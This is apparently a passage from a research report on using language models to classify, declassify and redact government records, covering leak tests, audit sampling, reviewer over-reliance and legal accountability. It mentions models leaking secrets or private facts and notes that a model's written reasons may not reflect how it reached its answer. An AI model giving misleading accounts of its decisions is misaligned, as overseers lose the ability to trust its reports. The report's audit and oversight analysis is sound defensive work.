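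In another test, a separate model censored each finished draft. Leaks fell from 38% of all tasks to 10%, but the share of tasks where the draft included everything needed also fell, from 63% to 23%. The censoring model had no information about the task, so it removed useful material too. An agency that adds a general-purpose filter to its assistant could run into the same problem.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar trade-off with personal information. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, from incomes to illnesses, and asked models to write to landlords, banks, doctors and others on their behalf. Prompts that stressed privacy made GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the recipient needed. GPT-5 also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, so the test partly compares the model with itself. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured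 Memory* (2026) adds that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

The test covers only personal privacy, but its result on repeated attempts matters for any assistant with full access. GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of the facts somewhere they didn't belong when it answered each task once, and 25.1% when it answered each task five times, because it leaked different facts each time. If a model has a chance p of leaking a secret each time someone asks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, that chance passes 50% after 35 attempts. A permission check gives the same answer every time, so repeating a request doesn't make a leak more likely.

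Training may work better than prompting. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues first had models reason explicitly about who should receive what. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The training examples were synthetic, but the improvement they reported carried over to PrivacyLens, which has human annotations. Other training can have the opposite effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may add private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that customises a model for its own work would have to retest how well the model protects private information.

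### Finding out what someone needs

In all these tests, the researchers told the model who the recipient was and decided beforehand what that person should get. A custodian has to work out both. If the Pentagon cost analyst asked for the embassy memo, a model could look up her assignment in staff records or draft a question to her supervisor, but nobody appears to have published a test of how well models do this.

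A model could safely do part of the work if it helped the memo's holder instead of the analyst. The holder would forward the analyst's request to the model, which would draft an extract with the likely rent but without the minister's name. If the model left the name in by mistake, the holder, who already knows it, would see the draft first and could remove the name before sending it. The holder would still have to read each draft carefully, but reading a short extract takes much less time than writing one.

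## How can a model's errors be found and counted?

To count a model's errors, an agency needs experts to read random samples of both the records the model released and the records it withheld. It can't rely on complaints, because wrongly withheld records are harder to notice than wrongly released ones. If a model releases a cable that names an informant, a journalist may notice, or the police may arrest the informant. If it withholds a harmless cable, the mistake usually stays hidden because readers can't see the cable.

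Some false releases stay hidden too. A foreign intelligence service that finds a source's name in a public archive has good reason to keep quiet about it. FOIA appeals don't catch such errors either, because they don't lead to a second reading of released records. As Baron and colleagues describe the process, when a requester appeals, a second reviewer, often a lawyer, rereads the records the agency withheld.

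### Why people overestimate what they have found

Lawyers have studied this problem for decades, because each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. The classic study is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). Two lawyers defending a large company needed documents from a collection of about 40,000. Paralegals searched it with IBM software and revised each search until a lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

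Blair and Maron then gave the lawyers samples of documents that the searches had not returned, without telling them where the samples came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average, and 79% of the documents they returned were relevant. The lawyers had seen only the returned documents, so the searches looked much better than they were.

The search software is long obsolete, but an official who reads only the records a model flags could make the same mistake. Other searchers have overestimated how much they found by even more. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, cite an experiment in which most people thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but the average found was 7%.

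### Sampling both piles

If a model sorts 462,000 old cables into a release pile of 450,000 and a withholding pile of 12,000, auditors who read only the withholding pile can count false withholdings but learn nothing about false releases. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections with identical withholding piles. Every cable in the release pile is harmless in one collection and secret in the other. The auditors would see the same evidence either way, so they could not calculate which collection they had.

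The auditors therefore need to sample both piles:

1. They fix the model, its instructions and its thresholds before drawing the sample.
2. They draw cables at random from each pile and shuffle them together.
3. Experts judge each cable without seeing the model's answer.
4. The auditors work out the share of sensitive cables in each sample and multiply it by the size of that pile.

| Pile | Cables | Sample | Sensitive in sample | Estimated sensitive in pile |
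|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 450,000 | 3,000 | 6 (0.2%) | 900 |
| Withholding | 12,000 | 600 | 455 (75.8%) | 9,100 |

The model caught 9,100 of the estimated 10,000 sensitive cables in the collection, a recall of about 91%. Its precision is about 76%, so it also withheld roughly 2,900 cables that were not sensitive.

The estimate of 900 missed cables is based on only six found in a random sample, and another sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for this luck, runs from about 330 to 1,960. If the model did catch 9,100 cables, its recall could be anywhere from 82% to 97%. An agency that reported only "91%" would hide most of this uncertainty.

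Finding no sensitive cables in the sample wouldn't show that the pile was clean. If a share p of the pile is sensitive, the chance that n cables drawn at random are all harmless is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 3,000 cables, p is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the pile could still contain up to about 450 sensitive cables. Reading 30,000 cables and finding none would lower the limit to about 45. To be 95% sure that no sensitive cables remained, auditors would have to read just over 95% of the pile, which would defeat the purpose of using a model.

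Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, in general, no method avoids this much reading. The number of records auditors must read grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses they want to rule out, even if they choose each record based on what they have already read.

The agency needs samples from both piles to calculate recall. If the model had caught only 1,000 sensitive cables, the same 900 misses would mean a recall of 53%.

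Developers can use the six misses to improve the model, but the audit won't describe the improved model, so the agency must draw a fresh sample to test it. The experts shouldn't see the new model's answers either, because a reviewer who knows that the model has cleared a document may read it less carefully. State Department officials wrote in FedScoop that reviewers received a small share of their cable model's decisions "for confirmation", but did not say whether the reviewers could see the model's answers.

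### Finding rare and grave errors

A random sample gives every cable the same chance of selection, but some errors do far more harm than others. If five of the 450,000 cables in the release name a living source, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. The agency could therefore run a sound audit, report excellent recall and still release a cable that leads to a source's death.

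Targeted samples help because auditors often know where serious errors are likely. They might search the release pile for cables that mention confidential contacts, weapons design or a country whose government recently changed. If 2,000 cables mention a confidential contact, auditors could read all of them, while the random sample would include only about 13. They could also read cables that the model nearly withheld.

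Blair and Maron used a similar method. For most requests, fewer than 2% of documents were relevant, so they sampled parts of the collection where they expected to find more. This gave them only an upper limit on recall, since they could not count relevant documents outside those parts. A targeted sample is good for finding errors, but the agency still needs the random sample to estimate the total.

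Auditors should also check whether errors fall unevenly on different groups. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) warns that a classifier could wrongly learn to associate an ethnic group with terrorism and then withhold too many records about its members. Overall precision might barely change if the group appeared in few records.

Auditors can plant test documents to check for dangers that are too rare to sample. They might write 200 realistic cables that reveal invented sources and mix them with real ones. If the model releases 10 of them, it missed 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. The test cables shouldn't contain markings or stock phrases that identify them as tests, and the agency must remove them before publication. The result also depends on how varied the invented sources are. If every one is a government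 minister, the test shows little about how well the model protects an embassy driver.

### Assisted review compared with reading everything

Auditors use human judgments to measure a model's errors, but people who read every document also miss a lot. Grossman and Cormack compared two ways of reviewing 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. In one, teams combined software with human judgment and read an average of 1.9% of the collection for each topic. In the other, law students and professional reviewers judged samples by hand, and the researchers estimated how they would have done on the whole collection.

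Over five topics, the assisted teams found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for the manual reviewers. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference in precision, the share of documents marked relevant that actually were, was much larger, at 85% against 32%.

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional manual reviewers had missed on two topics. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain errors and only 4% to be open to reasonable disagreement. On the topic of document destruction, for example, a reviewer had rejected an email in which someone wrote "I'll be shredding".

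The comparison's design somewhat favoured the software, because Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The comparison is still good evidence that reading every document does not guarantee a correct result. If an audit treats one reviewer's answers as the truth, it will count some of the reviewer's mistakes as the model's.

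Relevance is also easier to judge than sensitivity. The closest legal equivalent to release review is the search for privileged documents, which a party may withhold from its opponent, such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), assisted review has worked less well for privilege than for relevance, and many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time.

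### Language models in legal review

A study in June 2026 seemed to show that language models review documents much better than people. The law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, a language-model tool called aiR decided which documents were relevant. In the other, an older machine-learning tool ranked the documents and a team of 24 people made the decisions. Redgrave deliberately made the task hard. Its researchers explained in Conventus Law that a document did not count as relevant if it merely mentioned opioids or drug promotion.

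An independent expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents. Based on the expert's judgments, aiR had found 88% of the relevant documents and the human team had found 64%.

Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman, whose paper *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) explained most of the gap. They found that the human team had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. A process that needed the team's approval could therefore find at most about 66% of those documents, however good its software was. When they applied the same requirement to aiR, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%, slightly below the older tool's.

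When neither tool needed the team's approval, the older one found 97% of the relevant documents and aiR found 88%. But the older tool had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, so its high recall isn't very impressive. Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which did about as well as aiR after training on 2,000 of the human team's decisions.

The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 78% to 94% for aiR's recall and 52% to 75% for the human team's. The study also covers only one case.

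An agency should measure the model's suggestions separately from the final decisions. A reviewer who checks each proposed redaction can remove the model's false alarms but can also reject correct redactions. If the agency publishes only the recall of the final decisions, nobody can tell whether the model or the reviewer needs improving.

Language models have sometimes missed far more. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examines how well they choose studies for systematic reviews, in which researchers try to gather all the evidence on a question. In 46 of 54 tests, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers, and in the best test it missed 14%. Some of these models were small and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

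### How suggestions change what reviewers do

Many agencies plan to have people check a model's suggestions. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, describes a British experiment on how such suggestions affect reviewers. The eight participants knew about politics or international relations but were not professional reviewers. Each judged 60 real government documents in three batches of 20. According to an expert, five in each batch were sensitive.

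The reviewers had no help with one batch. For another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that caught three of the five sensitive documents and correctly passed 12 of the 15 harmless ones. For the remaining batch, every prediction was correct. The researchers varied the order of the batches and did not tell the reviewers how accurate the predictions were.

| Predictions | Sensitive documents found | Harmless documents passed | Words read per minute |
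|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 68% | 151 |
| Imperfect | 58% | 80% | 260 |
| Perfect | 85% | 77% | 244 |

Even imperfect predictions made the reviewers faster and more accurate. However, their average scores with the imperfect classifier were almost identical to its scores of 60% and 80%. They may have relied on it heavily, though they didn't simply copy it. Two reviewers found four of the five sensitive documents, so they must have caught at least one that the classifier missed. Three others found only two, so they must have rejected at least one correct warning.

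Even when the predictions were perfect and the screen flagged every sensitive document, the reviewers overlooked or rejected 15% of them. Adding a human reviewer to a very good model can therefore make the final result worse.

The classifier also displayed a confidence score for each prediction. Reviewers tended to agree with a prediction more often when its score was higher, but the differences between confidence levels were not statistically significant, and the score had no clear effect on reviewers' speed. With only eight reviewers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

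McDonald and colleagues found that people read about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the classifier than when they disagreed, so an official with a daily quota would have an incentive to agree. Reviewers in the experiment were asked to highlight sensitive passages and write a short comment on each decision, which limited rubber-stamping. An office that lets analysts approve a whole page with one click would lose that protection.

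A quarter of the documents in the experiment were sensitive, but a reviewer checking a release pile might see one sensitive record in 500, and may not be paying much attention after approving hundreds of correct releases in a row. Grossman and Cormack cite research showing that people searching images miss targets much more often when targets are rare, and suspect the same is true of document reviewers.

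An agency can estimate how many of a model's errors analysts miss by planting wrong suggestions in their normal work. Suppose an analyst catches 60 of 100 planted errors. If the model also made 400 errors of its own in that work, and they were as easy to spot, the analyst would miss about 160 of them. To find out whether the model's suggestions cause analysts' mistakes, the agency could give other analysts the same records without the suggestions. If those analysts release 10% of the sensitive records that the model wrongly cleared, while analysts who see its suggestions release 40%, the suggestions are misleading people.

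### When the experts disagree

All of these measurements depend on the experts' labels, and experts often disagree. McDonald and colleagues had previously asked four expert reviewers from British government departments to judge the same 50 documents. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The reviewers were applying exemptions in Britain's freedom of information law, so the figure may not hold for American classification.

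The choice of expert can greatly change a result. Grossman and Cormack describe a review of 5,000 documents in which a senior lawyer settled the disagreements between two teams. One team had found 77% of the relevant documents by that standard, but only 49% when the company's original decisions were treated as correct.

Label errors are especially troublesome in a release pile because so few of its records are sensitive. If experts wrongly labeled just 0.2% of harmless cables as sensitive, they would produce about six false finds in a sample of 3,000, and the estimate of 900 missed cables could come entirely from these errors. If they instead overlooked three sensitive cables in the sample, the estimate should be 1,350, and recall would fall from 91% to 87%.

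Two experts should therefore judge each cable independently. A second panel can then settle the cases where they disagree, check all the apparent misses and reread some of the cables that both experts passed. The panel shouldn't know what the model or either expert decided. If it confirms four of the six misses, the estimate falls to 600. The agency should publish both estimates, because the difference shows how much the result depends on judgment.

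The panel should also judge each cable by the facts as they stood when the model decided. Otherwise it will count as errors some decisions that were correct at the time.

### Logs, repeat runs and written reasons

An auditor who finds a bad release needs to know what produced it. For every decision, the agency should record the text the model received, the model's version, its instructions, the edition of the classification guide, any search results, the answer, and any change a reviewer made. Without this record, the agency can't tell whether the model misread the guide or used an old one.

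The agency also needs to keep the model version fixed for as long as it relies on the audit, because the measured recall may no longer apply if the supplier replaces the model. The agency could keep a hidden set of judged records and test every new version on it before use. A good result would support the change, but only a fresh sample would show how well the new version handles the records it now receives.

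The log will contain secrets, and it can also expose the reviewers. McDonald and colleagues warned in their 2019 paper that an audit might trace a classifier's bias to individual reviewers, and they wanted assurances that such data would not be used against those reviewers. Reviewers who fear being punished whenever they disagree with the model may simply agree with it.

Running the same records through a language model several times shows how much its answers depend on chance. One measure is the overlap between two runs, which is the number of records flagged in both divided by the number flagged in at least one. If two runs each flag 100 records and 90 of those are the same, the overlap is 90 out of 110, or 82%. People are inconsistent too. Cormack and Grossman report that when a state archivist judged the same records twice, the overlap for restricted records was 64%.

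The agency can send a record to a person when the model's answer changes between runs. But a consistent answer can still be wrong, because a model that misapplies an entry in the guide may do so on all ten runs.

A model's written reasons are also an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. An auditor can trace a simple classifier's prediction back to the weight of each word, which is why McDonald and colleagues preferred such classifiers in their early work. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Writing out the steps may improve its answer, but the steps aren't a complete record of the calculation and may leave out something that influenced the answer.

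An auditor can test a model's explanation for its decision by changing the document. Suppose the model withholds the embassy memo and gives the minister's private remark as its reason. The auditor deletes the remark and runs the memo again. If the model still withholds it, something else must also have affected the decision, perhaps the driver's medical details or a leftover "(S)". The auditor can remove these one at a time. This takes too long to do for every record, but it is practical for a sample.

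A reviewer should check a model's written reasons rather than trust them because they sound precise. If the model cites an entry in the guide, the reviewer can confirm that the entry exists and covers the passage. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data they had collected from published sources and asked a language model to check it. The model gave confident comments with page numbers but caught few of the planted errors. The researchers thought the model might have done worse because it was given many documents at once.

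### Who can audit secret records

The public can't repeat an audit of records it isn't allowed to read. Inspectors general and ISOO already have staff who examine classified documents, so they could draw the samples and hide the model's answers from the experts who judge the records. Their own staff may not know enough about a subject to judge each record. Experts who do know the subject often work for the agency whose model is being audited, and they may share that agency's habits. Pairing them with specialists from another agency would help, if those specialists are allowed to see the records.

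Agencies can't rely on official certification of the software either. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* found that, as of January 2021, no recognised body certified legal review tools or the methods for checking them. A certificate would be of limited use anyway, because a tool's recall on one agency's cables may not match its recall on another agency's emails.

Outsiders can still check the calculations if an agency publishes the size of each pile, how it drew the samples, the number of errors and how often the experts disagreed. These totals should reveal very little about any particular record, although a detailed breakdown could. For example, a table showing that an agency had withheld eleven records about one small country's defence minister would reveal that those records exist.

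Giving outside researchers the model is riskier. In 2019 McDonald and colleagues pointed out that neural networks, the type of program behind language models, can memorise sensitive text from their training, which an attacker may be able to extract. An agency that has trained a model on secret records could instead let researchers with clearances test it on the agency's own network, then check their results for secrets before publishing them.

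## Who may make the decision, and who answers when it is wrong?

In the United States a model has no legal power to classify information, and no agency can discipline it for a mistake. Officials may use one to propose decisions, and they answer for what they approve. But no federal rule specifies how carefully they must check a proposal, and agencies now handle so many pages that an official may have only seconds for each.

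### The power to classify and declassify

Obama defined an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing". Each delegation must identify the official by name or position. The official must train every year or lose the authority until they do. They must also put their name and position, or a personal identifier, on what they classify. An agency head can't delegate this authority to a model, because a model isn't an individual.

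Suppose a model marks the third paragraph of the embassy memo Secret, and no guide or source document covers the minister's remark. No authorised official made that decision, so the classification fails the first of the four conditions in Obama's order. If a journalist then requested the memo, the State Department would struggle to show that the paragraph was "in fact properly classified", as Exemption 1 requires. An authorised official could still classify it, but once a request has arrived, Obama's order requires a separate decision on each document, made with the personal participation or under the direction of the agency head, the deputy or the senior official who runs the classification programme. The department could manage this for one memo, but it would be nearly impossible for 10,000 files that a model had marked overnight.

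If the model only proposes the marking and an authorised official agrees, the official has made the decision. Officials can take advice from anywhere, but they must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure could cause themselves. An official who can only point to the model's output has arguably not made the decision.

Derivative classification needs no special authority, but each marking must show who applied it. If the embassy officer accepts a label that software suggests for her own memo, the marking names her. But no one is the obvious person to name when software labels two million stored files. The agency could name the system administrator, though he will have read none of the files. Its position is easier to defend if the model only applies a classification guide, because an authorised official has personally approved every entry in the guide. Even then, someone has to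 answer for each decision that an entry covers a particular passage.

A wrong label doesn't change the legal status of the information. If a classification guide makes the minister's remark Secret and the model marks it unclassified, the remark is still Secret. A colleague who trusts the label and emails the remark to a friend has disclosed classified information.

Only the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone the agency has authorized in writing may declassify it. The State Department's cable model had no such authority. It could clear cables because they are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an official exempts them. Legally, the model was selecting which cables people would review before that deadline. To use it on ten-year-old cables that were still classified, the department would need an official with declassification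 authority to approve the releases.

Need-to-know has the loosest wording. Obama's order calls it "a determination within the executive branch" and does not say that an individual must make it. Agencies' directives may be stricter, but a lawyer could argue that software may decide, as ordinary permission systems already do in practice. The order therefore leaves more room for a model in access decisions than in the others, even though published tests give the least reason to trust a model with them.

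### Who faces sanctions

Employees and contractors face sanctions if they "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" disclose classified information to unauthorised people, or classify information in breach of the order. The penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. An agency head must, at a minimum, promptly remove classification authority from anyone who shows reckless disregard or "a pattern of error". The order sets the same penalties for unauthorised disclosure and wrongful classification, but officials are almost never penalised for wrongful classification.

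Blame for negligence is hard to assign once a model is involved. If an analyst must approve 400 of a model's suggestions an hour and one of them exposes a source, the manager who set the quota may have been more careless than she was. The order covers him too, but an investigator will find only her name on the decision. To assign blame fairly, an agency would have to record who chose the model, who set its thresholds and who decided how much time reviewers got.

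Any model that reads enough documents will show a pattern of error, and the closest equivalent to removing its authority is to switch it off. Obama's order requires agencies to regularly review representative samples of their original and derivative classification decisions, which would include those made with a model's help. These reviews would help agencies see when to switch a model off. ISOO's director can also require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, though the agency may appeal to the President.

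### What the newer AI rules add

ISOO (2026) addressed AI directly in Notice 2026-01, issued on 30 March. The notice bars staff from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the required accreditation or protection. ISOO advised agencies to involve their security, technology and classification staff in deciding what a system may hold, and repeated that the existing rules on both kinds of information apply in full. It did not say who answers for a classification or release decision made with AI, so Obama's order still governs that question.

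One of the notice's definitions could mislead a buyer. ISOO defined "open" systems as those that keep learning from their surroundings, and "closed" systems as those that give consistent output for identical inputs. It gave pre-trained models without updates as an example of a closed system. But a language model that receives no updates can still label the same file differently on two occasions, as Google acknowledges of Gemini.

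The White House budget office, OMB, has gone further on accountability, but mostly for unclassified systems. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or significant effect on matters such as a person's privacy or "information marked as sensitive or classified". Agencies must test such a system before using it, have someone outside the development team review its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review. A named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

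OMB excluded AI that is part of a national security system, a category that under federal law includes networks for classified information. It also exempted the intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules. The memorandum can therefore apply to a FOIA tool on an ordinary network but not to a classifier on a classified network, so the words "or classified" in the definition cover little.

Redaction isn't on OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, so each agency has to decide whether its tool's output is a principal basis for what it releases. An agency could say that the analyst's judgment is the basis because an analyst checks every suggestion. OMB accepted that AI can be one step in a process without being a principal basis for the result, but it also warned that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. The answer ought to depend on whether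 the analyst really evaluates the suggestions. If the check is only a formality, an agency that counts it as real avoids the rules written for that situation, and OMB gave the public no right to enforce them. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

For classified systems, the current text is President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which replaced President Biden's. Trump kept "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for civil liberties, privacy and the law as they adopt AI, but he did not mention errors in classification. He also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, though it is not clear that officials have issued it. In *White House Publishes National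 Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

A later OMB memorandum, from December 2025, specifically requires language models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to Government Executive (2025), and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give staff a way to report models that break the rules. A classification tool that met this standard would flag that it couldn't determine whether the ambassador's meeting was already public, instead of guessing. Suppliers must also hand over documents on training and test scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, but a general accuracy benchmark would be of little use for judging how a model handles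 cables.

### The duty to give reasons

An agency that withholds a record under FOIA must give the requester a reason. In *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, Foster (2026) complains that agencies routinely send boilerplate. Foster, an Army lawyer at the Pentagon writing in a personal capacity, argues that by "reasons" Congress meant reasons sufficient for a reasonable requester to evaluate the agency's claim. If an agency redacted the driver's surgery from the embassy memo, "Exemption 6" would fail that test, but "a detail about an employee's health" would probably pass.

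Agencies usually explain in detail why they withheld something only when someone sues. They then give the court a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which lists each withheld document or passage, the exemption that applies and why it applies. An official supports the index with a declaration under penalty of perjury, and the judge decides whether the withholding was lawful. Requesters filed only 889 such suits in 2024 but made about 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,700 requests for every suit. Requesters who don't sue depend on the agency's first answer and perhaps an internal appeal.

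A model could improve that first answer, since it can quickly write a specific reason for every redaction. But it could also make bad withholdings harder to spot. A requester can tell that boilerplate offers no real argument, but a fluent paragraph about harm to continuing negotiations looks like one even if the negotiations ended years ago, and the requester can't see the redacted text to check.

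Going to court helps requesters least in national security cases, where the stakes are highest. The law tells judges to consider a withholding afresh, but in these cases they generally defer to the agency, and Foster notes that they usually rule for it without inspecting the records or letting the requester gather evidence. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), written by officials and requesters for the National Archives, recommends that Congress reaffirm independent review and create a specialist FOIA court. The argument for deference in *CIA v. Sims* was that the CIA's director knew the whole picture and judges did not. That argument is much weaker if the reason for withholding came from a model that had only the document and a guide.

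### Swearing to a model's reason

Suppose the journalist sues for the third paragraph of the embassy memo, and the model's recorded reason for withholding it is that release "would reveal a negotiating position while talks continue". The official who signs the declaration can read the paragraph, confirm with the embassy that talks are continuing, and decide whether she agrees. If she does, she can honestly swear to that reason, just as she could if it had come from a lawyer's draft or a junior analyst's note.

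She can't honestly swear that an official weighed the harm in 2028 if the log shows that an analyst approved the whole page in four seconds. She also can't vouch for talks she hasn't asked about. Federal court rules require declarations to rest on personal knowledge, but in FOIA cases judges let a supervising official rely on what subordinates learned in their work. A model is a poor fit for this exception, though an agency might argue that it is just another subordinate. The official can ask a subordinate how they know something and discipline them for inventing it, while a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. No court appears to have decided the question in 2025 or 2026.

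An agency that withholds information can usually defend the decision in court with a better reason than the one it gave the requester. This allows many careless decisions to stand when they happen to be right. It also means that an official may not seriously consider a model's redaction until the requester sues, which almost no requesters do.

### Companies and their suppliers

A company's contract with its model supplier largely determines who pays for a mistake. Suppose a model labels a merger plan Public, an employee forwards it, and the leak costs the company $20 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $300,000, the company bears at least $19.7 million. Commercial software terms commonly include such a cap and make the customer responsible for checking the output. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap for leaks, notice before the supplier changes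 the model, and a ban on training models on its files.

OMB recommends some of the same protections to agencies, including terms that stop a supplier from using government data to improve its commercial products without permission. Under a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, agencies should determine at the outset whether they are buying high-impact AI, but national security purchases are exempt, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. For those purchases, the White House wants contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially modifying a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would also keep a supplier from making an agency's audit out of date without the agency's knowledge.

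Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence already covers accidental disclosure in American federal lawsuits. A party that hands over a privileged document keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and it acted promptly to correct the mistake. The official notes to the rule add that using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as reasonable steps. A company that tested its model on a sample and asked for the return of five privileged emails it had missed within two days would be in a good position to keep the privilege, unlike one that tested nothing and waited two months. The parties can also ask the judge for an order under Rule 502(d) that disclosure in the case will not waive privilege.

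This works because the main harm is legal, and a judge can order the other side not to use the document. Nobody can protect a source this way once their name is on a public website.

### How long a signature takes

When asked who is responsible, agencies usually say a person reviews every recommendation. Federal staffing figures show roughly how much time the reviewer has.

Foster counts 5,628 staff handling FOIA requests in fiscal 2024. In 2025, requests rose to 1.7 million and the large agencies lost 16% of their FOIA staff. If every agency lost that share, about 4,730 people remained. If each worked 1,700 hours a year, they had about 4.7 hours per request for all their work, including searching for records and writing to requesters. If half of that time went to reading, they had about 8,500 seconds to read the records for each request. The reviewers in the British experiment read about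 250 words a minute with a classifier's help. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word page takes 72 seconds.

| Pages in the request | Seconds per page | Words the reviewer can read on each page |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | all 300 |
| 500 | 17 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | about 35 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 | about 18 |

On these assumptions, a reviewer can't read a request in full if it is longer than about 120 pages. Many requests produce only a few pages, which leaves more time for the long ones, but the staff also have old requests to clear. A fast model makes the shortage of time worse. Five analysts trying to keep pace with the health department's system in its eight-hour test would have had 11 seconds for each page and about one second for each redaction. Just reading the pages at normal speed would have taken 33 analysts.

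A reviewer who signs off on a model's suggestions has real control over the decision when she has time to read the passage, can find out the facts that determine its sensitivity, and can reject the suggestion without missing a quota. She must also see the passages the model didn't flag, or she can't catch the sensitive ones it missed. If she approves nearly all the wrong suggestions that the agency plants as a test, her signature mainly serves to assign blame after an error.

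An official signing for a large volume of documents can do so more honestly by stating that she has audited a random sample, knows the estimated rate of each type of error, and accepts those rates for this collection. This is close to the signature OMB requires for high-impact AI, and a senior official can give it without pretending to have read 100,000 cables. It works well for mass release of old records but poorly for FOIA withholding, because a requester is owed the reason for a particular redaction, which an average error rate doesn't provide.

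### How much authority to hand over

Agencies with backlogs argue that the alternative to using AI is often a long delay, not careful human review. The FOIA Advisory Committee reported that FOIA staff "are drowning", with more than 267,000 overdue requests even before the cuts of 2025. The Education Department then lost 54% of its FOIA staff and the Treasury 39%. Staff in the committee's focus groups said they wished they had AI-assisted redaction. A record that arrives three years late may be useless to the person who asked for it, so delay is also a form of withholding. Missed deadlines are the leading cause of FOIA lawsuits. The backlog is a strong argument for giving staff better tools, but a weaker one for letting the tools decide. The committee also asked Congress and agencies for enough money and people to do the work.

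David Cuillier warns that AI could become a powerful tool for secrecy because it removes a small restraint, the effort an official must now spend to black out a page. Few requesters go to court, so an agency that doubled its redactions would face little resistance. People already redact too much and too little in the same release. Yildirim recalls the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in which Representative Jamie Raskin found "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" while other passages exposed information about victims. Cuillier's fear is most convincing where an agency measures only the secrets it failed to redact, as the health department has so far done in public. If an agency also published its wrong redactions, critics could use them to hold it to account.

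Security officials worry about wrongful releases at scale. A careless reviewer may release one source's name, but a model that fails to recognize a certain kind of source may release every such name in the collection. The threat of dismissal also makes a person hesitate over a doubtful paragraph, but it has no effect on a model. These risks justify much stricter limits on using models for recent intelligence records than for 25-year-old cables about trade.

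Some would let models release records but not withhold them, which is how the State Department ran its cable review. This arrangement fits the law on old records well, because only withholding requires an exemption or a defensible reason. It also saves the most labour, because most old records are harmless. But the model releases records without human review, and nobody can undo a mistaken release, so the arrangement needs a low threshold for sending records to people and regular audits of those the model clears for release.

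Letting models withhold but not release would save almost no work, although a person could correct a false withholding later. In the State Department's test, the model proposed to withhold only about 1% of the cables, so people would still have had to read the rest, and most of its false withholdings would have stayed hidden. A model's decision to withhold is easier to defend as a temporary hold, which a person must confirm or lift by a fixed date. Obama set a 30-day limit for information that an employee has provisionally protected, and the same limit would keep a model's hold from becoming permanent just because nobody reviewed it.
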